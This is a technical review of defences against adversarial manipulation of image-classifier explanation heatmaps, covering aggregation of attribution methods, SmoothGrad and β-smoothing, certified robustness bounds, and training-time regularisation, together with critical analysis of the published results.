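Rieger and Hansen ran their attacks on VGG-16 with 100 ImageNet images. Their average combined the gradient map, guided backpropagation and LRP. They also attacked integrated gradients for comparison, but left it out of the average because it takes about thirty times as much computation as the others.

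In the main test, an adaptive attacker who knew the exact mixture tried to make an image's heatmap match that of another image. The attacker optimised the image on a copy of the network with a smooth activation function, and the final heatmaps came from the original ReLU network. The scores below measure how much closer the attack brought each heatmap to its target, so a lower score means more resistance. The last column gives the mean squared change to the image's pixels.

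| Heatmap under attack | Gain in correlation | Gain in top-10% overlap | Change to the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient map | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| AGG-Mean | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

The standard errors of the correlations and overlaps are about 0.01, so the gap is not due to chance. AGG-Mean also did better than each of the three methods it averages, which the bound does not guarantee. In the example pictures, the averaged heatmap still looks much like the original after the attack, while the heatmaps from the single methods mostly look like the target.

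They tested transfer separately, by attacking guided backpropagation and then computing the LRP heatmap of the altered image. For most of the 100 images, LRP moved less towards the target than guided backpropagation did, as measured by both correlation and top-10% overlap. They show this in a scatter plot, with similar plots for the other pairs of methods, but give no average that would provide a transfer rate like the 20% above. They also cite an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues that found limited transfer.

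If attacks on one explanation method transfer only weakly to others, a defender would be protected by keeping the choice of method secret or picking one at random for each image. Relying on this for long would be unsafe, because an attacker who knows the pool of methods can attack their average and make some progress against each.

The transfer argument does not cover model manipulation. When Heo and colleagues altered the network's weights, the false explanations carried over to all the methods they considered, and averaging does not correct heatmaps that are all false in the same way.

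In the third test, the attacker pursued a goal taken from Ghorbani's group: to remove all importance from a square in the middle of the heatmap, where the object usually is. After the attack, AGG-Mean kept 14% of the square's original importance, compared with 6% for the gradient map, 4% for integrated gradients, 2% for guided backpropagation and 1% for LRP.

The longer version gives different figures for this test: 31% for AGG-Mean, 21% for integrated gradients, 20% for the gradient map and 2% for the other two. Both versions describe the square as a quarter of the image in size, but it starts with 34% to 41% of the heatmap's importance in one and only 9% to 11% in the other. This would make sense if one version meant a quarter of the area and the other a quarter of the width, but neither says so. AGG-Mean did best in both versions, but still lost between 69% and 86% of what it was supposed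 to protect.

### How much the experiments establish

A gain of 0.54 in correlation is a partial success for the attacker. If the original and target heatmaps were uncorrelated, the manipulated average would correlate with the target at 0.54, which could mislead someone who glances at it. Rieger and Hansen write in their introduction that the explanation "stays robust" even against a fully informed attacker. Their results support the weaker claim that, on this network, the same kind of attack raises the correlation about 70% as much for the average as for the three methods in it.

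Even that comparison depends on how strong each attack was. The attack on AGG-Mean changed the image less than any other. If we take square roots to convert the squared changes into distances, the attack on the gradient map moved the image about 1.4 times as far as the attack on AGG-Mean, and the attack on guided backpropagation moved it about 2.9 times as far. Rieger and Hansen take the small change as further support for their defence, because it fits their idea that averaging removes vulnerabilities. The optimiser may have found no useful direction in which to change the image, but a weaker attack would look the same. Rieger and Hansen ran 1,500 optimisation steps against AGG-Mean and otherwise followed the settings that Dombrowski's group had used for single methods. They don't report what happens with more steps or a larger change to the image. In the three-method example above, a step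 1.73 times as long was enough to cancel the benefit of averaging. Repeating the test with the same attack budget for every heatmap would be informative.

Rieger and Hansen don't report the starting similarity, which limits the possible gain. Averaging several methods tends to cancel the speckle peculiar to each and keep what they share, such as a bright region near the centre, which could make the averaged heatmaps of unrelated images more alike. If these heatmaps already correlated at 0.3, a gain of 0.54 would be 77% of the largest possible gain. The starting correlation can't matter much for integrated gradients, because a gain of 0.82 means it was at most 0.18.

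They also report mean squared error, on which AGG-Mean hardly differs from the gradient map. The attack reduced the squared distance to the target by 0.89 units for AGG-Mean, 0.92 for the gradient map and 3.25 for guided backpropagation. Averaging shrinks the distances between heatmaps anyway, so this measure isn't very good for comparing methods. But the figures suggest that guided backpropagation produces more sharply peaked heatmaps than the gradient map, so it may have more than a third of the influence on AGG-Mean.

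The average did not include Grad-CAM, and the three methods it did include were about equally easy to manipulate, with gains from 0.74 to 0.81. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when one method is much more stable than the others, which is when averaging could do harm.

It also means that the evidence for accuracy and the evidence for stability concern different averages. Their most accurate average, as measured by segment-removal tests, combined the gradient map, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. They report no attack results for it. Their most stable average under attack had only three members, two of them among those five, and has no segment-removal score.

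### Later ways of combining methods

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, retested AGG-Mean and AGG-Var and proposed choosing the weights separately for each image. They used 500 ImageNet images and five networks. Seven methods went into the average on four of the networks and six on the fifth, MLP-Mixer, where guided backpropagation was not available. To measure stability, they added random noise to the image and recorded how much the heatmap changed on average. Lower numbers are better:

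| Network | Best single method | AGG-Mean | AGG-Var | Weights optimised for stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 0.515 (guided backpropagation) | 0.596 | 0.582 | 0.424 |
| AlexNet | 0.430 (guided backpropagation) | 0.480 | 0.476 | 0.349 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.483 (guided backpropagation) | 0.529 | 0.518 | 0.410 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.747 (VarGrad) | 0.586 | 0.568 | 0.505 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.554 (VarGrad) | 0.663 | 0.631 | 0.473 |

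VarGrad scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies over noisy copies of the image. On four of the five networks, AGG-Mean was less stable than the best single method. On VGG-16, the seven methods averaged 0.81, so AGG-Mean's 0.596 falls between that average and the best method's score, as expected from the bound. AGG-Var was slightly more stable than AGG-Mean on every network.

These results are hard to compare with Rieger and Hansen's, even for VGG-16, the one network both groups used, because the two studies used different sets of methods and different disturbances. Doing well in one test is not a guide to doing well in the other. Guided backpropagation was the most stable method on VGG-16 under random noise, yet the targeted attack raised its correlation with the target by 0.77.

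The optimised weights do better than any single method because they take account of how the heatmaps move together. Let $d_i$ be the change that a random disturbance causes in method $i$'s heatmap, and let $\omega_i$ be the method's weight. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. The procedure then looks for the weights that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_i \omega_i d_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} \omega_i \omega_j\, \mathbb{E}[d_i \cdot d_j]$$

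This is a quadratic problem with a single best value, which standard software finds quickly. Suppose two methods have average squared changes of 1 and 4, and their changes are always at right angles. Equal weights give an average squared change of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is higher than that of the more stable method alone. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.80, which is lower than that of either method. In the experiments, Decker's group estimated the weights from 50 random disturbances and checked the result on 200 new ones.

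Optimising for stability alone would give all the weight to a heatmap that never changed, whether or not it explained anything. Decker and colleagues recommend a version that also penalises heatmaps whose scores fail to predict how the network's output changes when parts of the image are blurred. This version is slightly less stable, for instance 0.456 against 0.424 on VGG-16. They also warn that any weakness shared by all the methods would carry over to the combination, and advise using a varied set.

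The experiments did not include an attack on the combined heatmap. The worst-case measure is only the largest change among the random disturbances, and weights tuned to such noise may be the wrong ones for resisting an attack. Weights that depend on the image could also give an attacker something extra to manipulate. The weight of a single method often ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across images, so an attacker might be able to alter an image to shift the weight towards whichever method is easiest to control, though this is untested speculation.

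Bhatt and colleagues were mainly interested in other qualities, including simplicity, which averaging can easily reduce. If one method puts all the importance on one pixel and another puts it all on a different pixel, each explanation is as simple as possible, but their average splits the importance equally between the two pixels. The researchers designed two procedures to search for a combination simpler than the plain mean.

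To improve stability, they instead averaged explanations from a single method, the Shapley value, which divides a prediction among the features according to what each adds to every possible group of the others. Their scheme explains a new case by averaging the Shapley values of its nearest neighbours in the training data, giving closer neighbours more weight. Average sensitivity fell from 0.16 to 0.07 on census data, from 0.22 to 0.13 on measurements of iris flowers and from 0.47 to 0.31 on hospital records. The largest change in explanation fell less, and on the iris data only from 1.20 to 1.18. These figures come from comparing the explanations of neighbouring data points, with no attacker involved.

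In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) average explanations across models. They train a neural network, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same table of data, explain each with its own method and average the three explanations. If one model predicts a different class from the other two, they first reverse the signs of its scores so that all three explanations refer to the same class. The neural network's explanations were the most stable on average, so here too combining explanations did not beat the best single one. They state that they consider only non-adversarial changes. The combined explanation also describes what the three models have in common, so it is of limited use to an auditor who wants to know why one particular model made its decision.

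*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) addresses a different problem, despite its similar name. Its ensemble is one model run many times on random subsets of the features, and it explains the combined vote. It guards against attacks that change a few features to alter the prediction. Its guarantee is meant to ensure that the changed features rank among the most important, so that the explanation exposes the attack. The guarantee does not cover input manipulation, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

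*MESD* averages explanation methods with weights that the user can set or optimise, and tests the stability of its explanations with random noise and masked features. It justifies the averaging partly by saying that earlier work showed a reduction in adversarial vulnerability, but the paper it cites, by Bhatt and colleagues, contains no attack. The relevant measurements come from Rieger and Hansen, who used 100 images and a single network.

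## Smoothing a single explanation method, and what it can guarantee

A defender can also use a single explanation method and average its heatmaps over many noisy copies of the image. Smilkov and colleagues proposed this in *SmoothGrad* (2017) to remove speckle from gradient maps. Later researchers tried it as a defence, found a substitute that needs less computation, and proved limits on how far any attacker can move a smoothed heatmap.

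### How smoothing works

SmoothGrad adds fresh random noise to the image $N$ times, computes a heatmap for each copy, and averages them:

$$h_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The notation on the right means that every pixel gets its own Gaussian random value with standard deviation $\sigma$. The review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) gives the usual $\sigma$ as 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. The method $h$ can be something other than the gradient map. Smilkov's group found that smoothing also made integrated gradients and guided backpropagation more visually coherent.

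With enough noise, some copies of the image land on each side of a sharp bend in the network's surface, before and after an attack. Moving the image a short way changes the proportion on each side only slightly, so the averaged heatmap also changes only slightly.

Too much noise pushes pixels outside the valid range. A completely black pixel, for example, goes below zero in half the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these invalid copies add noise to almost every SmoothGrad heatmap, and puts its share at about 12.6%.

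In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) also try uniform noise, which makes all changes within a fixed radius $r$ equally likely and excludes larger ones.

Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the network instead of the image. Their method, β-smoothing, replaces each ReLU with the softplus function when computing the explanation:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z}), \qquad \text{with slope } \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta z}}$$

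A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, while the softplus slope rises gradually, and more gradually for smaller $\beta$. The original ReLU network still makes the predictions, so it needs no retraining (training a network with softplus from the start is a separate defence). β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy, typically 10 to 50.

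Dombrowski's group found that a $\beta$ of around 1 works well in practice, but the right value probably depends on the network. When they used softplus in their attacks, they had to start from a higher $\beta$ on DenseNet-121 than on the other networks, because at lower values its heatmaps no longer resembled those of the ReLU version.

### Smoothing the two-unit network

The two-unit network from the discussion of curvature gives a numerical example of the effect at the same two points, A (0.49, −0.51) and B (0.50, −0.49). With softplus, each unit contributes its weight vector multiplied by the unit's slope.

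| | ReLU | Softplus, β = 100 | Softplus, β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope of the $w_1$ unit at A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Slope of the $w_1$ unit at B | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Heatmap at A | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.85, −0.57) | (0.82, −0.12) |
| Heatmap at B | (1.41, 0) | (1.18, −0.23) | (0.83, −0.12) |
| Angle between the heatmaps | 45° | 23° | 0.4° |

With $\beta = 1$, the heatmap hardly changes between the two points. But at A it gives pixel 1 about seven times the weight of pixel 2, even though the ReLU network responds equally to both there. This is why critics object that a smoothed map explains a different network.

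For a network with a single ReLU unit, $g(x) = \mathrm{relu}(w \cdot x)$, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that adding noise to the image and replacing the ReLU come to the same thing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim p_\beta}\big[\nabla g(x - \epsilon)\big] = \nabla g_{\beta/\|w\|}(x), \qquad p_\beta(\epsilon) = \frac{\beta}{(e^{\beta\epsilon/2} + e^{-\beta\epsilon/2})^2}$$

Here $g_{\beta/\|w\|}$ is the same network with a softplus of sharpness $\beta/\|w\|$, and $\epsilon$ is noise in the direction of $w$. The average gradient over the noise is $w$ times the share of noisy copies of the input for which the unit is on. For noise with density $p_\beta$, this share exactly equals the slope of the softplus, which is an S-shaped curve.

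The density $p_\beta$ is close to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about $1.74/\beta$, so $\beta = 100$ corresponds to noise of about 0.017. With Gaussian noise of that size and very many noisy copies, the two-unit network's SmoothGrad gradient turns by 22 degrees between A and B, compared with 23 degrees for softplus.

The theorem does not extend to deep networks. For these, Dombrowski's group report only that the two kinds of smoothing give visually similar heatmaps, so *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (Lim, Lee and Kim, 2021) overstates the result when it describes them as identical.

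### Attacks on the smoothed heatmap

Dombrowski and colleagues first tested smoothing against an attacker who does not know about it. They recomputed the heatmaps of images they had already manipulated, using smaller and smaller values of $\beta$. For all six explanation methods they had attacked, the heatmaps became less like the attacker's target and more like the originals. SmoothGrad with ten copies had the same effect as they increased the noise.

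They then ran adaptive attacks on the smoothed heatmaps. For β-smoothing they attacked all six methods with $\beta$ set to 0.8, and for SmoothGrad they attacked the gradient map and LRP. Each comparison used 100 targeted attacks. The manipulated heatmaps were mostly less similar to their targets than without smoothing, as measured by correlation, structural similarity and mean squared error. The attacks had to change the image as much as they did without smoothing, or slightly more. SmoothGrad and β-smoothing gave about equal protection.

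Smoothing therefore made the heatmaps harder, but not impossible, to manipulate. The paper reports these results only in charts and sets no threshold for a successful attack, so readers can't tell how often an attacker would still get a usable false heatmap.

The attacks also differed in length. For four of the six methods, the attack on the β-smoothed heatmap ran for 500 optimisation steps, while the attack on the unsmoothed one ran for 1,500 larger steps. This may be because a smoother function is quicker to optimise, but a longer attack might have been more successful. The attacks on SmoothGrad ran for the full 1,500 steps, so that result is somewhat more convincing.

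Lim and colleagues conclude from earlier work that softplus and SmoothGrad give only partial protection. They propose searching for a single mask that keeps the network's prediction the same across a batch of noisy copies, with a penalty on the mask's total size. They report that such masks recover the original class of ordinary adversarial examples, which is a different goal from keeping a heatmap stable.

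### A bound that shrinks with the noise

Softplus lowers the curvature bound of 2019 in proportion to $\beta$, but that bound also contains a constant that depends on the network's weights and may be huge. Wang and colleagues prove a bound for SmoothGrad that does not involve the weights at all. It needs only a limit $F$ on the size of the network's output, which is 1 if the output is a probability. The argument has four steps:

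1. With infinitely many copies, SmoothGrad is the gradient of a blurred network, $f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x + \epsilon)]$, whose output at each point is the average output of the original network $f$ over the noise.
2. The Hessian of the blurred network is

$$H(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\epsilon\epsilon^\top - \sigma^2 I)\, f(x + \epsilon)\big]$$

   This formula contains no derivatives of $f$, so the kinks of a ReLU network do no harm.
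3. Because $f$ never exceeds $F$ in size, the part with $\epsilon\epsilon^\top$ and the part with $\sigma^2 I$ each have a norm of at most $F\sigma^2$ inside the expectation. The norm of $H$ is therefore at most $2F/\sigma^2$.
4. Putting this norm into the curvature bound for gradient maps gives, for a change $\delta$ to the image:

$$\|h_{\text{SG}}(x + \delta) - h_{\text{SG}}(x)\| \le \frac{2F}{\sigma^2}\,\|\delta\|$$

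Doubling the noise divides the bound by four. The bound holds at every input and for any network with a bounded output, a considerable improvement over bounds that multiply the norms of all the layers.

The bound is still too weak to rule out realistic attacks. For an output that is a probability, with $\sigma = 0.2$ on pixels that run from 0 to 1, the bound is 50 times the length of the change to the input. The smoothed gradient equals $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon f(x+\epsilon)]/\sigma^2$, so its length is at most about $0.8F/\sigma$, or 4. Two smoothed gradients can therefore never differ by more than 8, and the bound adds information only if the change is shorter than 8/50, or 0.16. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard colour image, a change of that length alters each value by about a tenth of one brightness level out of 255.

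Wang and colleagues also give a condition under which smoothing beats the plain gradient. Let $L$ be the length of the longest gradient within distance $\delta$ of the image. Two such gradients differ by at most $2L$, which over a distance of $\delta$ is a rate of $2L/\delta$. SmoothGrad's limit of $2F/\sigma^2$ is lower than this when

$$\sigma > \sqrt{\delta F / L}$$

For example, if $F = 1$, $L = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, then $\sigma$ must exceed 0.1. Meeting the condition takes less noise if the network has steeper gradients, and more if the protection must cover a larger distance.

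However, the condition compares only upper limits, so the smoothed gradient may change more than the plain one even when its limit is lower. The two-unit network's plain gradient is constant within a distance of 0.7 from the point (−1, −2). The smoothed gradient does change there, because Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 1$ reaches past the nearest kink. Smoothing can make a heatmap less stable at points away from any kink.

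Wang and colleagues tested smoothing by attacking each method's own heatmap, using 50 copies per heatmap for the smoothed methods. They limited the change to any pixel to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels and measured the cosine distance between the original and manipulated heatmaps, which is 0 when the patterns are identical. The table shows the area under the curve of this distance across the four limits for the targeted attack of Dombrowski's group, where lower is better.

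| Explanation method | CIFAR-10 | Flower photographs | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient map | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Uniform smoothing | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

On ImageNet, smoothing roughly halves the damage compared with the plain gradient map. On the smaller images, SmoothGrad is hardly better than integrated gradients. By rank correlation, it does worse than the plain gradient on CIFAR-10 (1.70 against 1.82, where higher is better).

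They suggest that image size may explain the difference. But they also used SmoothGrad with 20% noise on ImageNet and only 10% on the smaller images, and their theorem predicts that more noise gives more stability. The attacks ran for 50 steps, so these figures probably understate what a longer attack could do.

In a separate test on 200 ImageNet images, they attacked the plain gradient map and then computed the other heatmaps for the altered images. Integrated gradients changed considerably more than either smoothed method. This matters because attacking SmoothGrad directly takes many times more computation, as every step requires a pass for each noisy copy.

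### From a bound to a certificate

The $2F/\sigma^2$ bound assumes the worst case for every image. A certificate can be tighter if it takes into account how consistently the noisy copies of a particular image agree.

Suppose that some yes-or-no statement is true for a share $p$ of the noisy copies, for instance that pixel 7 is among the most important 10%. An attacker now moves the image by $\delta$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap a good deal if the move is small compared with the noise. The share of copies for which the statement holds therefore can't fall below

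$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, and $\|\delta\|_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. With $p = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and a change of length 0.1, the share stays above 0.78. The argument depends only on the overlap of the clouds, so it holds for any network and any attack strategy. It is known as randomised smoothing, and researchers first used it to certify predictions.

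Levine, Singla and Feizi applied it to heatmaps in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019). The argument does not suit ordinary SmoothGrad, because a gradient can be arbitrarily large and a few copies with extreme gradients could dominate the average. Their method, Sparsified SmoothGrad, therefore sparsifies each noisy gradient map before averaging, for instance by setting its largest scores to 1 and the rest to 0. Each pixel's average score is then a share between 0 and 1, like $p$ above.

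The certificate guarantees a minimum top-$k$ intersection, the fraction of the $k$ most important pixels that stay among the top $k$, after any change up to a given Euclidean length. For example, suppose two pixels have average scores of 0.9 and 0.5, with $\sigma = 0.2$. After a change of length 0.1, the higher score is at least 0.78 and, by the same argument, the lower one is at most 0.69, so they can't swap places. Their order is guaranteed for changes up to a length of 0.128.

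*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Liu and colleagues later tightened the certificate and extended it to other ways of measuring the size of a change. These certificates give one number per image, so a radiologist given a guaranteed overlap of 60% would not know which 60% of the highlighted pixels to trust.

### Certificates from uniform noise

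Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, use uniform noise to certify the cosine similarity between the original and manipulated heatmaps. They describe their work as the first theoretical guarantee for the robustness of explanations, although Levine's group had published one five years earlier. The method works as follows:

1. Average the heatmaps of all images within a ball of radius $r$ around the image $x$, and call the result $h(x)$.
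2. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $\epsilon$, the ball moves too. As long as $\epsilon$ is less than $2r$, the old and new balls overlap, and images in the overlap count equally in both averages.
3. Only the parts outside the overlap can change the average. Let $V_U$ be their total volume and $V_S$ the volume of one ball. If no single heatmap is longer than $M$, the smoothed heatmap changes by at most $a = M V_U / V_S$.
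4. Convert this length into a limit on the cosine similarity:

$$T = \frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2 + a^2}}$$

For $r = 3.5$ and an ordinary network, Wang and Kong report a guaranteed similarity of 0.9 against any change of length up to 0.40 on MNIST and 0.27 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they would need a radius of about 75 to withstand a change of length 0.5. They use 100,000 noisy copies per image and report that one ImageNet image takes about 15 seconds.

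These numbers are not reliable, because step 4 contains a mistake. The formula assumes that the worst possible change is at right angles to the original heatmap, but a change that also points partly backwards turns the heatmap further. Take a heatmap of (5, 0) and a change of length 3. A perpendicular change gives (5, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original. The change (−1.8, 2.4) also has length 3 but gives (3.2, 2.4), with a similarity of 0.80. The correct limit is

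$$\sqrt{1 - a^2/\|h(x)\|^2}$$

and it applies only if $a$ is smaller than $\|h(x)\|$. Otherwise the attacker might cancel the original heatmap completely, and there is no guarantee at all. The published formula still gives up to 0.71 in that case. All the lower bounds that Wang and Kong tabulate for changes of length 0.5 or more, on MNIST and ImageNet, are below 0.71, so none of them guarantees anything.

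There also seems to be a problem with $M$. An average of heatmaps cannot be longer than the longest of them, so $\|h(x)\|$ is at most $M$. Even the published formula then requires $V_U/V_S$ to be at most 0.48 for a similarity of 0.9. On MNIST, which has 784 pixels, a move of 0.40 with a radius of 3.5 gives a ratio of about 1.8. The cause may be the paper's assumption that integrated gradients is bounded because its scores add up to the change in the network's output. Large positive and negative scores can cancel in that sum, so the sum does not limit the heatmap's length.

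The idea of comparing overlapping balls is sound. With both points corrected and a radius of 3.5, it could at best guarantee something for changes up to a length of about 0.17 on MNIST or 0.012 on ImageNet. These limits are small because, in high dimensions, two balls share very little of their volume unless their centres are very close together.

Wang and Kong checked their bounds by attacking 10,000 images 20 times each and found no violations. This is some evidence that the smoothed heatmaps are fairly stable, but it doesn't show that the bounds are correct, because a stronger attack might still violate them. They also tried center smoothing, an earlier general-purpose certificate for outputs with many components. Its upper bounds on one minus the cosine similarity ranged from 1.2 to 2.0, and the largest possible value is 2, so they ruled out almost nothing.

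### Certifying individual pixels

Anani and colleagues certify each pixel separately, which tells the viewer which parts of a heatmap to trust. Their procedure treats a heatmap as a division of the image into important and unimportant regions:

1. Choose a percentage $K$. In any heatmap, mark the top $K$% of pixels as 1 and the rest as 0.
2. Make 100 copies of the image with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.15$, and compute a marked heatmap for each.
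3. For each pixel, test whether the more common mark has a probability above a threshold $\tau$, set to 0.75. If the test succeeds with 99.9% confidence, the pixel gets that mark. If not, the method abstains and shows the pixel in grey.
4. The mark of every certified pixel then stays the same under any change to the image shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$$

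The radius follows from the overlap argument. A mark with a probability above 0.75 keeps its majority after a change of that length. Like the other certificates, this one covers only the smoothed result, so the heatmap computed from the original image alone can still change.

The number of copies limits what the test can certify. To show with 99.9% confidence that a probability exceeds 0.75, at least 89 of the 100 copies must agree, and more if the test corrects for checking many pixels at once. At a stricter threshold of 0.95, Anani and colleagues found that no method had any certified pixels. This is unavoidable with 100 copies, because if a mark's probability were exactly 0.95, all 100 would agree on it 0.6% of the time, which is more than the permitted error of 0.1%. A larger radius at the same noise level requires a higher threshold, and therefore many more copies. Anani and colleagues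 instead increased the noise to reach radii of 0.17 and 0.22, but most methods then had fewer certified pixels.

A radius of 0.10 is small for an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8 brightness levels, as in the experiments of Ghorbani's group, is a change of length 12. That is about 120 times the certified radius, so the certificate does not cover it. An attacker who changes only one colour value could move it by about 25 levels and stay within the radius.

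Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images that two of the networks classified with high confidence. They computed each heatmap at the pixels and at the network's last spatial layer, which gives a coarser map. At the pixels, close to 0% of the heatmap was certifiable for the gradient map, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. LRP did much better, and RISE, which covers the image with random masks and records how the network's output changes, had the highest share of certified pixels.

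RISE also takes a great deal of computation here. It uses 6,000 masks per heatmap, so certifying one image with 100 noisy copies takes 600,000 runs of the network.

The Grad-CAM family did poorly at the input pixels but had many certified pixels at the last layer, where these methods normally operate. On the convolutional networks, the gradient map and guided backpropagation also had very high shares of certified pixels at that layer, because they produced an almost constant grid pattern that hardly depended on the image. In a test of finding which of four images in a grid contained the evidence for a class, these two methods picked the right image no more often than chance.

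The share of certified pixels can also mislead because it counts pixels certified as unimportant. Suppose $K$ is 5% and a method ranks the pixels at random in every copy. Each pixel then falls outside the top 5% in about 95% of copies, well above the threshold of 0.75. With enough copies, every pixel would be certified as unimportant, although the method explains nothing. At $K = 50$%, the same method would have no certified pixels.

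The certificates are also coarse. A pixel marked 1 at $K = 25$% is guaranteed to stay in the top quarter, but it could move from first place to the bottom of that quarter. Anani and colleagues partly make up for this by overlaying the maps for several values of $K$, which gives a few levels of importance. For example, LRP marks the eye of a fish at $K = 5$% and the whole fish at 50%.

### Smoothing on networks already trained for stability

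Smoothing helps less on a network whose heatmaps are already stable. Wang and Kong compared four networks on CIFAR-10, attacking the smoothed heatmaps directly. One network was trained normally, and another, IG-NORM, was trained with a penalty on changes in integrated gradients. The third used TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and the fourth, IGR, used TRADES with an added penalty on changes in the direction of integrated gradients. The table gives the top-k intersection after the attack, so higher is better.

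| Heatmap | Ordinary | IG-NORM | TRADES | IGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient map | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Gradient map, smoothed | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Smoothing made both methods' heatmaps more stable on the ordinary network. It made them slightly less stable on the networks trained with IG-NORM and TRADES, and hardly affected them on the network trained with IGR. Rank correlations followed much the same pattern. The largest gain was for integrated gradients on the ordinary network, where the correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.38.

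The ordinary gradient map's improvement from 0.34 to 0.39 is smaller than it looks. The attack targets the top $k = 1{,}000$ of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, and two unrelated heatmaps would share about a third of their top 1,000 by chance. If the table uses the same $k$, a score of 0.34 means the attacked heatmap overlaps the original about as much as an unrelated one would, and 0.39 is only slightly better.

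The smoothing was also very weak. Noise spread uniformly over a ball of radius 0.5 in 3,072 dimensions changes each value by only about 0.009, or 0.9% of the range if pixels run from 0 to 1. Standard SmoothGrad uses noise of 10% to 20%. Stronger noise might help more, including on the trained networks, but Wang and Kong did not test this. Yeh and colleagues found in 2019 that smoothing makes explanations less sensitive. Wang and Kong attribute the disagreement to how each study measured sensitivity, since the earlier one used the distance between explanations and theirs uses the order of the pixels.

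With this amount of noise, training made far more difference than smoothing. Under attack, the IGR network's unsmoothed gradient map kept 84% of its top values, while the ordinary network's smoothed map kept 39%.

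## Regularising the network during training

Smoothing leaves the trained network unchanged, including its sharp bends. In 2020 Dombrowski and colleagues instead tried to train networks that bend less, so that every heatmap computed from them would be more stable. They used weight decay, softplus activations and a penalty on the Hessian norm. These are all forms of regularisation, which makes training favour some networks over others that fit the data about equally well.

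Unlike in β-smoothing, the network here also trains and predicts with softplus, so the heatmap describes the network that actually makes the decision.

### Weights, activation functions and curvature

Weight decay shrinks every weight $w$ slightly at each training step:

$$w \to w - \alpha\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_0}{\partial w} + \lambda w\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the ordinary training loss, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. Engineers already use weight decay routinely because it helps networks generalise to new data. Dombrowski's group justify using it for heatmaps, and softplus along with it, by a bound on the Hessian. For a fully connected softplus network with $L$ layers, let $P_m$ be the product of the Frobenius norms of the first $m$ weight matrices. Then

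$$\|H\|_F \le \frac{\beta}{4}\, P_L\, (P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_L)$$

The factor $\beta/4$ is the maximum rate at which the slope $s$ of the softplus activation changes. The slope rises from 0 to 1 at the rate $\beta s(1-s)$, which is largest at $s = 1/2$.

The products come from differentiating the network twice. The network's gradient is a product of weight matrices and activation slopes, one of each per layer. Differentiating again gives one term for each layer $m$, in which the slope at that layer is replaced by its derivative with respect to the pixels. That derivative depends on how fast the input to layer $m$ changes with the pixels, so the weights of all the layers up to $m$ appear a second time. Each term is therefore $P_L$, the product over all the layers, multiplied by $P_m$, the product over the layers up to $m$.

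In the two-unit network used earlier, both weight matrices have a norm of $\sqrt{2}$. The last layer has no activation function, so only the term for the first layer remains. The bound is therefore $2 \times \sqrt{2} \times \beta/4$, or about $0.71\beta$, which is twice the true maximum. With $\beta = 1$, the bound limits the change in the gradient over the step of 0.022 from A to B to 0.016, whereas in the ReLU network the gradient changes by 1.

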